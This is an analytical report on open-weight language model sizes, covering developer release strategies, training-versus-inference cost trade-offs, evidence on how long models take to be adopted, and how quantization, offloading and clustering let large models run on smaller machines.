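Better training methods have let small models match older large ones on reasoning tests, and Li checked whether the same had happened with factual knowledge. If it had, scores for models of a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Li found a rise of 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In mixture-of-experts models, total size predicted knowledge better than active size (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), so a developer can add knowledge by adding experts that rarely run. A deployer can partly make up for a small model's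 missing knowledge by connecting it to a search engine, so knowledge is a weaker reason for size when search is available.

Developers can also use large models to train smaller ones. In distillation, a small model (the student) is trained to imitate a large one (the teacher), often on text the teacher has written. Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way. A teacher can be worth its cost even if no customer ever uses it. When a developer publishes both a teacher and its students, the teacher raises the average size of new models but most downloads are of the students, so the gap would persist even if everyone had a large server.

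Revenue may be another reason. theCUBE Research argues that free weights are often a way to sell something else, such as hosted access, cloud services or chips. Moonshot AI publishes Kimi K3's weights and also sells access to the model. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) describes its prices as well below those of the premium models it challenges. Few customers can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so most need a host. According to CloudRift, the licence sets a commercial condition for companies that earn more than $20 million from selling model access. That condition gives Moonshot some protection against large rival hosts. This arrangement suits Moonshot, but it doesn't prove that the company chose the model's size to increase revenue, since better performance would be a sufficient reason.

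### Different developers, different strategies

Developers differ widely in the size of the models they publish, according to Hugging Face's data for January to August 2026. Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai publish almost nothing below 70 billion parameters. The largest new open-weight model from a Chinese developer had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, depending on the month. In five of the seven months that theCUBE Research examined, the largest from an American developer had fewer than 130 billion.

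theCUBE Research thinks the four companies release huge models to prove their technical ability, become known abroad and attract customers for hosted access. Brand and Lambert place MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) among the companies whose stated goal is to train models at or near the frontier. A company with that goal gains less from a 1-billion-parameter model, however many people download it.

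Alibaba's Qwen team releases models of all sizes. Six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters were downloaded 32.9 million times in February 2026, about as often as all the models from six other developers combined, a group that includes Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Nvidia. Programmers can test an idea with a small Qwen model on a laptop and later move to a larger one. Brand and Lambert say Alibaba also uses its open releases to sell its closed models. Tencent has small models too, but its Hy4 Preview, which Willison covered in September 2026, has 770 billion parameters.

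Chip makers also publish models because a model that runs well on their chips is a demonstration customers can try for themselves. AMD and Nvidia each published more than 200 new open models in this period, more than anyone else. AI World counts over 600 from Nvidia in a year. AMD trained its 16-billion-parameter Instella-MoE on its own Instinct chips, according to Interconnects (2026). AMD also converts other developers' models for its hardware.

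Companies that sell finished products often need only a small model. Brand and Lambert cite JetBrains, which makes programming tools, and Photoroom, which makes a photo editor. Such companies can publish a specialised model without hurting their sales because customers pay for the product built around it.

Developers' release strategies affect the size gap. A developer that publishes only huge models raises the average size of new models, while Qwen's small models dominate downloads and lower the average size of downloaded models. Most American releases above 100 billion parameters are built on Chinese models, so one expensive training run can lead to several large models that are counted as new.

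### When a smaller model costs less

Larger models cost more every time someone runs them, and this gives developers a reason to train a smaller model on more text. For a dense model with *N* parameters, the computation is roughly:

total operations = 6 × *N* × training tokens + 2 × *N* × tokens processed in use

Training a model takes about three times as many operations (additions and multiplications) per token as running it, because the developer also has to calculate how to adjust each parameter.

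To compare two models fairly, one needs to know how much extra training makes up for a smaller size. Hoffmann and colleagues published a formula for this in 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated in 2024, it is:

prediction error = 1.82 + 482 ÷ *N*^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ *D*^0.366

*D* is the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens comes close to the lowest error possible for its training budget. A model half that size needs about 3.6 trillion tokens to reach the same error. The table gives the computation for both models in units of 10²³ operations.

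| | 70 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Each trillion tokens in use | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Total after 1 trillion tokens | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| Total after 10 trillion tokens | 19.9 | 14.6 |

The smaller model costs more to train, but the two models' total costs are equal after about 2.4 trillion tokens of use. A service with 100 million users who each process 1,000 tokens a day would reach that point in 24 days. After 10 trillion tokens, the smaller model's total cost is 27% lower. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana et al., 2023) presents this kind of calculation and concludes that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer than Chinchilla recommends.

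The result depends on who pays for inference. A company that sells access only through its own service pays for both training and inference, so it has a strong reason to minimise the total. A developer that gives the weights away pays for training, but other deployers pay for their own inference. The developer therefore has less reason to reduce inference costs, though it may still want a model that is cheap to run because users prefer one.

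For a mixture-of-experts model, *N* in the cost formula is the active size, so developers can limit the cost by keeping the active part small while the total size grows. A host can spread the cost of the extra memory this requires over hundreds of simultaneous conversations, but someone who runs the model alone has to pay for all of it. This design can therefore make a large model cheap for a host but too expensive for everyone else, which is probably a large part of why new open-weight models need more memory than ordinary machines have.

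### The largest models since GPT-4

The best closed models appear to have shrunk between 2023 and 2024. Developers didn't disclose their sizes, so Erdil estimated them from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo reached about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil calculated what it would cost to run models of various sizes on H200 chips and concluded that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as GPT-4. He said the 200 billion figure could be off by a factor of two. He guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 400 billion.

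Open-weight models gave firmer evidence because their sizes are public. Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion) both outperformed the original GPT-4 on a combined set of benchmarks.

Erdil attributed the change mainly to the surge in demand after ChatGPT, which made inference a much larger share of costs. According to the Chinchilla law, earlier models had also been too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Small models improved through distillation and through training on text that other models had generated at great expense. Models that reason before they answer gave developers another reason to keep models small. If a model writes ten hidden tokens for each visible one, its inference costs per visible token rise elevenfold.

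Competition for chips also held back large training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that one very large run would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. It cites an estimate that inference took 44% of the company's computing power.

Erdil didn't expect the shrinking to last, because the move to the Chinchilla law could happen only once and better chips make larger models cheaper to serve. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold in three years. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a speculative forecast, adds that developers may run short of training text by 2028. If so, they could no longer make up for a model's smaller size by training it on more text.

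Closed models appear to have grown again in 2025 and 2026. Li estimates from the models' factual knowledge that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters and Claude Fable 5 about 3.5 trillion. His estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction, so GPT-5.5 could have from 1.6 to 14 trillion. Even the low end is several times Erdil's estimates for 2024 models, though it is slightly below GPT-4.

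*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates minimum model sizes from how well models have memorized famous texts. It puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 433 billion parameters or more and gpt-5.3-chat at 217 billion or more. These minimums are compatible with Li's figures, but also with hardly any growth since 2024.

The consultancy Omdia, by contrast, found that frontier models had grown in size by only about 5% a year since 2021, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026). The starting point may explain the low figure. Google described a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters in 2021, and a series that begins there would look nearly flat. Open-weight models, whose sizes are public, have clearly grown, for example from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3.

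### Data that would separate the explanations

The easiest test uses data that Longpre and colleagues have already released. Someone could compare the mean size of new models with the mean size of downloads in the same year, counting only text generators that developers trained from scratch. If most of the gap disappeared, the mix of tasks, copies and old models would explain it better than a shortage of machines would.

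Records of how many tokens hosts serve from models of each size would show how much use is missing from download counts. OpenRouter's published figures cover only ten models a month on one service. Large hosts have far better records but also have commercial reasons to keep them private. If the average model across many hosts, weighted by tokens served, were larger than the average new model, the size gap would exist in downloads but not in use.

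Researchers could test the hardware explanation by surveying deployers about how much memory they have, which models they considered and why they rejected the larger ones. Someone with 128 GB who runs a 1-billion-parameter model isn't short of memory. Hugging Face may already have part of the answer, since it lets visitors filter for models that fit their chip and could compare the chip's memory with the models they download.

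Hugging Face could also measure automation by separating requests that fetch a file from those that only check it, and by leaving out known testing services. Friedman would add the number of active deployments, the computation per request and how busy the hardware is.

The rise in chip prices during 2026 offers another test of whether hardware limits the size of the models people run. If it does, downloads of models that need a gaming card or a server should have slowed more than downloads of models that run on any laptop, and people should have moved to versions with fewer bits per parameter. Demand for large models also helps push chip prices up, which would complicate the comparison.

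## How long after its release is a model adopted?

Some people download a new model within days of its release, while many laboratories and computer programs still use models that are several years old. Any single figure for the adoption lag therefore depends on whom it covers and what counts as adoption. Longpre and colleagues write that the lag between development and deployment "may span over a year". They say the size gap suggests this, but neither the original paper nor the 2026 revision includes a calculation to support it.

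### Estimating a delay from model sizes

Model sizes could give an estimate in the following way. Take the mean size of the models people download in one year, then find the earlier year in which newly created models had the same mean size. The time between the two years is the lag:

mean size created in year (*t* − lag) = mean size downloaded in year *t*

The average model downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion parameters. If the mean size of new models rises every year, the lag for 2025 exceeds a year only if models created in 2024 already averaged more than 20.8 billion, nearly twelve times the 2024 download average of 1.76 billion. The condition for 2024 is much easier to meet, because models created in 2023 needed to average more than 1.76 billion, about twice that year's download average. Readers can't check either condition, since the paper doesn't give the mean size of created models.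 The method also couldn't show a lag of more than three years for 2025, because Hugging Face's creation dates start in 2022.

Even with the missing means, the result might not be an adoption lag. Suppose developers release one small and one large model a year, both sizes double annually, and everyone downloads the small model on the day it comes out. Sizes are in billions of parameters:

| Year | Small model | Large model | Mean size created | Mean size downloaded |
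|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 2023 | 2 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| 2024 | 4 | 28 | 16 | 4 |

The average model downloaded in 2024 is as large as the average model released in 2022, so the method gives a lag of two years, even though everyone downloaded their model within a day of its release. The method measures how long ago the average new model was as small as today's average download. This matches the adoption lag only if people want the larger models and start using them as soon as they can.

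### The one-year limit on downloads

Longpre and colleagues exclude downloads of models more than a year old from their main analysis of usage, to filter out automated traffic. They add that a better or more efficient model is usually available well within a year. But data filtered this way can't show anyone adopting a model more than a year after its release. If a hospital chose a two-year-old model after careful testing, for example, the filter would remove its download along with the automated traffic.

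It is unclear whether the filter applies to the size comparison, because the captions of the developer and country charts mention it but the size chart's caption doesn't. If it applies, the comparison includes only models less than a year old, so the use of older models can't explain the size gap. If it doesn't, automatic downloads of small old models lower the mean size of downloaded models and make the lag look longer.

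The revision's tests with other age limits don't resolve this, because they don't cover model size. They show that many downloads go to models more than a year old, including text encoders such as BERT. Longpre and colleagues attribute these downloads to automated software. That is probably true of many of them, but the tests can't separate automated downloads from deliberate ones.

The dates cause a further problem. Google released BERT in 2018 and the download records begin in June 2020, so every recorded download of BERT came more than a year after its release. Yet one version of BERT has 2.9% of all-time downloads after filtering, the joint highest share of any model. The filter must therefore use a later date, probably when the model's page appeared on Hugging Face. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) excludes GPT-2 and the BERT variants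 for this reason, and gives their upload date as 2 March 2022, long after their release.

Longpre and colleagues released data that would allow a more direct measure. For models uploaded since 2022, someone could subtract each model's creation date from the dates of its downloads and publish the distribution of ages at download, with and without the filter.

### How old are the models scientists use?

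The most detailed evidence of slow adoption comes from research papers. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech group studied the use of foundation models, which they define as models that are expensive to train but easy to adapt to many tasks. They selected 1,629 such models released by 2024 from a list by Epoch AI and found 522,248 papers that cite them.

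A paper can cite a model without using it, so Trišović and colleagues extracted 1.43 million citations, each with three sentences of context, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini sort them into three categories: background, use of the model as it is, and use after further training. They count the last two as adoption. A paper counts as an adopter if at least one of its sentences falls into either category.

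This rule magnifies small errors. In a hand-labelled sample, the classifier mistook 4.6% of background sentences for adoption. If errors are independent, a paper with ten background sentences has a 38% chance of at least one mistake (1 − 0.954¹⁰). The team therefore estimated the rate of false adopters among papers with different numbers of citing sentences and subtracted the false adopters from the totals. The corrected share of publications that adopt a foundation model rose from 0.06% in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024. Counting every citation as adoption would have overestimated the total for the last five years by 160%.

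In 2015, the average size of the models scientists adopted was 5.4 times that of the models developers built. Scientists favoured image-recognition networks such as VGG and ResNet, which were large for their time. They kept using models of similar size after 2018 while developers built larger ones, and by 2024 the average model built was 6.9 times as large as the average model adopted. Nearly three quarters of the models scientists adopted that year had fewer than 1 billion parameters, compared with just over a quarter of the models developers built.

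Trišović and colleagues probably averaged the logarithms of model sizes, which gives very large models much less influence than they have in an ordinary mean. For computer science, they report an average adopted size of 137 million parameters and an upper quartile of 2 billion. If a quarter of adoptions involve models with at least 2 billion parameters, those alone bring the ordinary mean to at least 500 million. If the 6.9-fold gap was calculated with the same kind of average, it describes typical models better than the means of Longpre and colleagues do.

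The data also allow a rough version of the size calculation. Suppose the two averages were equal in 2018 and adopted models stayed the same size until 2022. Adopted models then grew 4.1-fold by 2024, so the average model built must have grown about 28-fold since 2018 (4.1 × 6.9), or 1.74-fold a year. At that rate, developers take about three and a half years to increase model size 6.9-fold:

lag = ln 6.9 ÷ ln 1.74 ≈ 3.5 years

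Adopted models grew a little before 2022, which would shorten the lag slightly. Scientists could also produce this result by choosing new but small models, as in the invented example.

Two features of the comparison widen the gap independently of delay. Image-recognition models account for 62% of adoptions but 18% of the models built, while language models account for 25% of adoptions and 51% of the models built. Image-recognition models are usually much smaller than language models, so the mix of tasks explains part of the gap. Developers also never released 26% of the models on the list. Scientists elsewhere couldn't adopt these, whatever their size, so they exaggerate the gap if they are larger than average.

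Model age is more direct evidence because it doesn't depend on size. The table shows how old models were when papers that used them came out. The third column gives the range for the middle half of adoptions.

| Field | Average age in years, 2019–2024 | Middle half | Most adopted model | Average age since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistics | 3.3 | 2–4 | BERT-Large (26%) | 3.6 |
| Chemistry | 3.3 | 2–4 | AlphaFold 2 (56%) | 3.5 |
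| Biology | 4.0 | 2–5 | AlphaFold 2 (41%) | 4.0 |
| Economics | 4.6 | 2–6 | BERT-Large (15%) | 4.3 |
| Computer science | 4.7 | 3–6 | ResNet-152 (12%) | 4.9 |
| Medicine | 5.4 | 4–7 | ResNet-152 (14%) | 5.8 |
| Physics | 6.0 | 4–8 | ResNet-152 (16%) | 6.2 |

A field can have a low average without following new releases closely. The average in chemistry is low mainly because more than half of chemists' adoptions involve AlphaFold 2, a 2021 model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Unless chemists switch to something newer, their average will rise by almost a year every year. In ten of the twelve fields with enough data, models were already older on average in papers since 2023 than over the whole period.

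The average fell only in economics. The field's most adopted model since 2023 was Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, which Meta released in April 2024. The model's 14% share comes from a small sample, since economists adopted only 44 different models in that time. But it shows that researchers can publish work with a fairly large model within months of its release.

Trišović and colleagues suggest that the cost and technical demands of large models hold scientists back. That could explain why scientists use small models, but not why they use old ones. A laboratory that can run ResNet-152, which dates from 2015 and has about 60 million parameters, could also run many newer models of the same size. Researchers have other reasons to stay with a familiar model, such as keeping their results comparable with earlier papers.

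Publication delay also inflates the ages. Trišović and colleagues measure from the model's release to the paper's publication, so each age includes the time spent on research, writing and peer review. They don't discuss this among their limitations. If eighteen months typically pass between choosing a model and publishing the results, the average age at the time of choice would be 1.8 years in linguistics and 4.5 in physics. The delay would then account for nearly half of the reported figure for linguistics and a quarter of the one for physics.

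Average age also differs from the time a group takes to adopt a model. If a laboratory starts using a model on its release date and publishes one paper a year with it for ten years, the model's average age across those papers is about five and a half years. The figures therefore reflect both late adoption and long use after prompt adoption.

The study covers mostly English-language papers and detects only models that authors cite. It misses scientists who edit a manuscript with ChatGPT without saying so, and may miss those who cite a model in the introduction and use it later without citing it again. Its data end in 2024, so they don't cover the very large open-weight models of 2025 and 2026. Habits may have changed quickly since then. Between 2020 and 2023, scientists' use of models available only through a hosted service grew by 423% a year, compared with 24% for open-weight models.

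### Do larger models lead to better papers?

Trišović and colleagues argue that scientists lose out by using small models. Among papers published since 2020, using a model with ten times as many parameters is associated with about 1.2 times as many citations and a 0.9-point higher journal impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles). If the pattern held over the whole range, a paper that used a 100-billion-parameter model would have about 1.7 times as many citations as one that used a 100-million-parameter model.

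The team controlled for the year and field of publication, but not for other differences between the papers. Laboratories with the money for large models can also afford more staff, better data and more ambitious projects, and their researchers may already be well known. Topic could also matter, because computer science includes both image recognition with older networks and work on chatbots, which has attracted far more attention since 2022. A paper on chatbots would probably use a larger model and collect more citations even if model size had no effect on the paper's quality.

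The relationships are also weak. The regressions account for 9% of the variation in impact factor and 14% of the variation in citations. Trišović and colleagues reasonably call the evidence "suggestive". A comparison of papers by the same laboratory on the same topic would be more convincing. Better still, a funder could allocate computing time by lottery and compare the winners' papers with those of the other applicants.

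### The first weeks after a release

Online discussion of models follows a very different timescale. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) collected the comments and pull requests (proposed changes) on 1,122,334 Hugging Face models between May 2022 and December 2024. Activity on a model lasted 43.5 days on average. Even among models with at least 100 days of activity, comments peaked soon after the start and fell sharply during the first 50 days.

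Users stayed on the site after they stopped discussing a model. Choksi and colleagues counted 769% more comments in the last three months of the data than in the first three. They also found that, among models tagged for MLX, Apple's software for running models on Apple chips, discussion kept moving to the newest release. They call groups that move this way "nomadic". The pattern suggests that some people try new models almost as soon as they appear and then move on.

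Only 8.5% of the models in the study had any comments or pull requests, and those had about two participants on average. Many of the MLX comments came from people who had technical problems running a model on their own computer, and such questions naturally come early. A company whose software has worked since the first week has no reason to post anything, even if it runs the model for years. In its spring review, Hugging Face cites the six-week average as evidence that engagement with open models peaks almost immediately, and concludes that developers need frequent updates to stay relevant. The data support an early peak in discussion, but they don't measure how long people keep using a model.

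Downloads may follow a similar path. Bhandari and colleagues recorded daily totals from September 2024 and found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose sharply at first and slowed after several weeks. They suggest that existing users already had the model by then and that new users preferred more recent ones. To describe the growth, they adapted a formula for the citations that a scientific paper collects over time:

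total by time *t* = e^(λ × Φ((ln *t* − μ) ÷ σ)) − 1

Φ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. The constant μ determines how soon growth starts, σ how long it lasts and λ how high the total goes. Because Φ can't exceed 1, every curve of this kind eventually levels off.

For DeepSeek-R1, the team had only 20 days of data and used the formula to predict the rest of the first 75 days, so part of the flattening in R1's curve is a forecast. The forecast was 1.3 billion downloads by day 75. That was at least 50 times too high, since no language model above 250 billion parameters had more than 24.8 million downloads in Lambert and Brand's count from May 2026. The team also applied the formula to the number of fine-tuned versions of each model, but it could not fit ten of the fifty models with the most versions.

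A model's popularity can keep growing after the first few weeks. Kimi K2.5's score on Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric rose sixfold between its first week and its ninetieth day. Its early lead therefore understated its later success, although the metric is relative, so the rise doesn't prove that Kimi's daily downloads increased.

People who use models through a host can switch even faster, because they don't have to download or install anything. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, for instance, reached its large share of OpenRouter's tokens in the month after its release.

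### Old models at the top of the charts

The most downloaded models are old. In The AI Wire's list of the 25 most downloaded in 2026, 13 date from 2022 and none from 2026. Timing explains a small part of this. The list was made in August, so a model released in June had only two months to accumulate downloads. But even a model released in January would have needed extraordinary growth to come close to the downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the leading search component.

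Some of the 13 are probably even older than their listed dates suggest, since Hugging Face's records also date BERT, an older model, to 2022. Unless The AI Wire corrected for this, the models it dates to 2022 may have been released earlier.

High download counts for these models in 2026 may also result from decisions made years earlier. If someone at a company set up testing software in 2021 to fetch the same model every night, that one decision still adds 365 downloads a year. The charts are good evidence that programs keep requesting old models, but we can't infer much from them about how long people wait before trying new ones.

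Companies often have good reason to keep a model they have built software around. A search tool, for example, can't compare the numbers from two different embedding models, so a company that switches has to process its whole archive again and check that the results haven't become worse. Someone who chats with a model can switch by choosing another from a menu.

### Quick adoption and long use

Quick adoption and long use can produce both the six-week bursts of discussion and the average ages of several years. Suppose developers release comparable models at a steady rate and 1,000 people start using each one on its release date. Of these, 900 move on after six weeks, and the other 100 build the model into their software and keep it for three years.

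The 900 contribute 5,400 weeks of use (900 × 6) and the 100 contribute 15,600 (100 × 156), so about 74% of users at any given time are among the 10% who keep their model. The average model in use is 59 weeks old, even though nobody in the example delayed adoption. A survey of current users would find these older models, while a count of comments would show interest fading after six weeks.

The example shows why an average age of over a year is not evidence of a year's wait, though real users do delay, and some scientists probably choose models that were already years old when their project began. The research papers and download charts support Longpre and colleagues if they mean that models in use are often more than a year old. But if they mean that most deployers wait more than a year before they can use a new model, they would need evidence about people who wanted a model when it came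 out and couldn't run it. Such people may never adopt that model and may instead wait for a smaller one that performs as well, so their wait is a capability lag.

Hugging Face could measure the adoption lag among people who download models. It can already tell from its logs when the same user downloads a model repeatedly within a day. If it can also link a user's downloads over longer periods, it could publish the time between a model's release and each user's first download. These figures would count a test that downloads the model every night only once, and would show how many people adopt a model in its first week, its first year or later.

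## How is a large model made to run on smaller machines?

Someone whose machine is too small for a new model can store its parameters with fewer bits, keep part of it in slower memory or divide it between several computers. They can also use a smaller model that a developer has trained to imitate the large one. Compression lets DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, run on laptops with 128 GB of memory. Kimi K3 has ten times as many parameters, and the smallest version that the company Unsloth offers still needs about 610 GB.

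### Rounding the parameters

Quantization stores parameters as whole numbers from a short range. Suppose someone wants to store the four parameters below with 4 bits each. They take the largest one, ignoring its sign, and divide it by 7 to get a scale of 0.1. They then divide every parameter by the scale, round to the nearest whole number and save the results along with the scale. When the model runs, the software reverses the division:

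whole number = round(parameter ÷ scale)
recovered parameter = whole number × scale

| Original | 4-bit number | Recovered | Error | 2-bit number | Recovered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 4 | 0.40 | −0.02 | 1 | 0.70 | +0.28 |
| −0.13 | −1 | −0.10 | +0.03 | 0 | 0.00 | +0.13 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.03 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| −0.70 | −7 | −0.70 | 0.00 | −1 | −0.70 | 0.00 |

The 2-bit columns use only the values −1, 0 and 1, with a scale of 0.7. The error can reach half the scale, which is 0.05 at 4 bits and 0.35 at 2 bits. At 8 bits it would stay below 0.003.

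If the group also contained a parameter of 2.80, the 4-bit scale would rise to 0.4, and both −0.13 and 0.07 would round to zero. Common formats therefore divide the parameters into small groups and give each group its own scale. With a 16-bit scale for every 32 parameters, a 4-bit format uses 4.5 bits per parameter.

Converters can also round some parts of a model more coarsely than others. *DwarfStar*, a program by Salvatore Sanfilippo for running a few large models on personal machines, uses 2-bit versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in which only the selectable experts are stored at low precision. The parts that every token passes through keep their original precision. The experts make up most of the file, so this saves nearly as much memory as compressing everything.

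Developers can prepare a model for rounding by simulating it during training, so that the parameters adjust to it. Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3 and published the model's experts at 4 bits. The 1.56 TB file is therefore already compressed, and the "4-bit" conversion in Unsloth's *Kimi K3* is only 3% smaller. Making the file much smaller requires going below 4 bits.

Some developers already publish 1-bit models. *Four weeks of open weights* lists one with 27 billion parameters that takes up 3.9 GB and produces about 44 tokens per second on a laptop.

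### How much quality rounding costs

Accuracy losses at 8 bits are usually small. Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *Does Quantization Affect Models' Performance on Long-Context Tasks?*, tested five models on inputs of at least 64,000 tokens and on tasks that require long answers. Accuracy fell by about 0.8% on average at 8 bits, but at 4 bits some scores on long inputs fell by as much as 59%. The losses also varied between models, and with one 4-bit method, Llama 3.1 70B lost 32% on a task where Qwen2.5 72B lost little.

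Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, got better results at 4 bits. They tested models that reason before they answer and found almost no loss in accuracy when they rounded only the parameters to 4 bits. Below 4 bits, accuracy became unreliable and depended heavily on the difficulty of the task. The two studies are compatible because a maths problem usually starts with a short question. Someone who tries a 4-bit model on a few such problems could miss a failure that appears only when the model has to find a detail in a long report.

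For Kimi K3 below 4 bits, Unsloth compared its own conversions with the original:

| File size | Average bits per parameter | Same first choice of token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,560 GB | 4.5 | original precision | 1.46 |
| 861 GB | 2.5 | 90.4% | 1.74 |
| 711 GB | 2.0 | 84.1% | 2.13 |
| 649 GB | 1.9 | 81.2% | 2.36 |
| 594 GB | 1.7 | 78.9% | 2.58 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens that actually come next. The original model had a perplexity of 1.46, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 69%, compared with 39% for the smallest version.

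The third column, which Unsloth calls "accuracy", measures how often the compressed model and the original rank the same token first. A different token can be just as good, so 79% agreement doesn't mean that 21% of the output is wrong. If disagreements were independent, the smallest version would match the original's first choices for 20 tokens in a row less than 1% of the time, and the 861 GB version 13% of the time. The compressed models will therefore write different answers, and only tests on real tasks can show how much worse they are. Unsloth's page gives benchmark scores for Kimi K3 but no separate scores for the compressed files.

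The quality of a conversion doesn't depend on file size alone. Unsloth measured a perplexity of 54.56 for another publisher's 619 GB version, 21 times that of its own 594 GB version (lower is better). Unsloth has an interest in this comparison, and a value that high may mean the file is faulty. But a user who chooses a download by size can't detect a poor conversion or a faulty file.

Independent tests are scarce and small. In *Tried running DeepSeek V4 Flash-0731 on a single DGX Spark with llama.cpp*, Morishige tested Unsloth's 2-bit and 3-bit files for DeepSeek-V4-Flash because Unsloth had published quality figures only for 4 and 8 bits. Both versions answered five simple questions correctly. The 3-bit version also made all six tool calls correctly, repaired a small program that had failed 5 of its 12 tests, and summarised a 66,000-token Japanese document with no errors that Morishige could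 find.

He ran each task once and warns against reading too much into the results. Six successes out of six are still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 40%. His tests also don't show whether a model with 284 billion parameters at 3 bits works better than one with 200 billion at 4 bits. The two would take up about the same space, and an owner of a 128 GB machine would most want to know which is better.

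### Using slower memory

DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 13 billion of its parameters for each token. Unsloth's 2-bit file takes up 90.9 GB, or 2.6 bits per parameter on average, so the active part comes to about 4.2 GB. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, has 128 GB of memory shared between its processor and graphics chip and can read 273 GB per second:

273 GB per second ÷ 4.2 GB per token = 65 tokens per second

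A dense model with a file of the same size could produce only three.

Morishige measured 17.4 tokens per second, about a quarter of the limit of 65. The true limit is probably lower, because the parts that run for every token usually have more bits than average. Unpacking the rounded numbers also takes time. The 3-bit file is 15% larger than the 2-bit one but ran only about 5% slower, which suggested to Morishige that reading from memory wasn't the only bottleneck.

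The context also takes up memory. Morishige calculated that each token takes about 29 KB, so a context of 131,072 tokens fitted in memory alongside the 3-bit file, but the model's full context of a million tokens would not.

An ordinary PC's graphics card has fast memory but not much of it. The software can use the card for the parts of the model that every token needs and leave the experts in main memory, a method called offloading. Unsloth's *Kimi K2 Thinking* estimates that the trillion-parameter model of that name runs at one or two tokens per second with a 24 GB card and 256 GB of main memory. If part of the model has to stay on disk, the speed drops below one token per second.

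*DwarfStar* uses the disk more selectively. It keeps the always-active parts in memory, fills the remaining space with experts, and reads the other experts from the solid-state drive when a token needs them. Suppose three quarters of the 4.2 GB needed for the next token is already in memory. A drive that reads 7 GB per second would take 0.15 seconds to read the rest, which limits the model to about seven tokens per second. *DwarfStar* recommends this method for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 64 GB laptops.

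Hobbyists have taken the idea much further. Willison describes one who ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on a laptop with 96 GB of memory, and another who ran a 397-billion-parameter model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second. At that speed, a 500-token reply takes about 14 minutes.

Kimi K3 is harder to offload because it has 104 billion active parameters, eight times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. 0dev's *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* describes a user who ran a 2-bit version on a machine with 768 GB of main memory and two RTX 5090 cards. At exactly 2 bits, the active parameters take up 26 GB, so generating four tokens per second requires reading about 104 GB per second. An RTX 5090 can read its own memory about 17 times as fast, but the two cards together hold only 64 GB.

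0dev's *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp* reports that another user had 512 GB of main memory and two RTX 6000 cards but got only 0.23 tokens per second. That user relied on unfinished software, so the result may be a poor measure of what the hardware can do.

These speeds matter more for Kimi K3 than for a model that answers immediately, because Kimi K3 always reasons first. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the user waits 42 minutes for an answer at four tokens per second, or 12 hours at 0.23 tokens per second.

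### Dividing a model between computers

In pipeline parallelism, one of two common ways to divide a model, each computer holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next computer. Sanfilippo ran a 4-bit version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger counterpart of V4-Flash, on two Mac Studios with 512 GB each. The first computer needed around 41 milliseconds per token and the second around 46, for a total of 84 to 92 milliseconds, or about 11 tokens per second. Each computer sat idle while the other worked, because the model can't start on a token before it has finished the previous one.

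All the tokens in a long prompt are known in advance, so when two computers share a model, the first can start on the next part of the prompt while the second is still working on the previous part. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on two MacBooks, this made reading the prompt 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast as on one. In a separate test that used the same file on one machine and then on two, producing text was 19% slower on two.

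In tensor parallelism, the computers split the grids of numbers within each layer and all work on the same token. They have to combine their results at every layer, so even a short delay in the connection adds up. Weinbach (2025), in *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, reported that Kimi K2 went from 5 to 25 tokens per second when Apple let connected Macs read each other's memory directly. The time per token fell from 200 milliseconds to 40, so communication had been taking at least 160 milliseconds per token.

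A cluster of four Mac Studios with 512 GB each can run Kimi K3 this way. MindStudio reports a speed of about 14.7 tokens per second and a price of around $16,000 per computer. It says three computers would not have worked because the model's grids divide evenly only between one, two, four or eight. The cluster took about four hours to build a web application that a hosted service finished in 15 minutes. The service used other models, so this compares two products a customer might choose, not two ways of running Kimi K3. The four Macs cost around $64,000 in total, about a fifth of the price of the cheapest eight-chip H200 server, which couldn't hold the full model.

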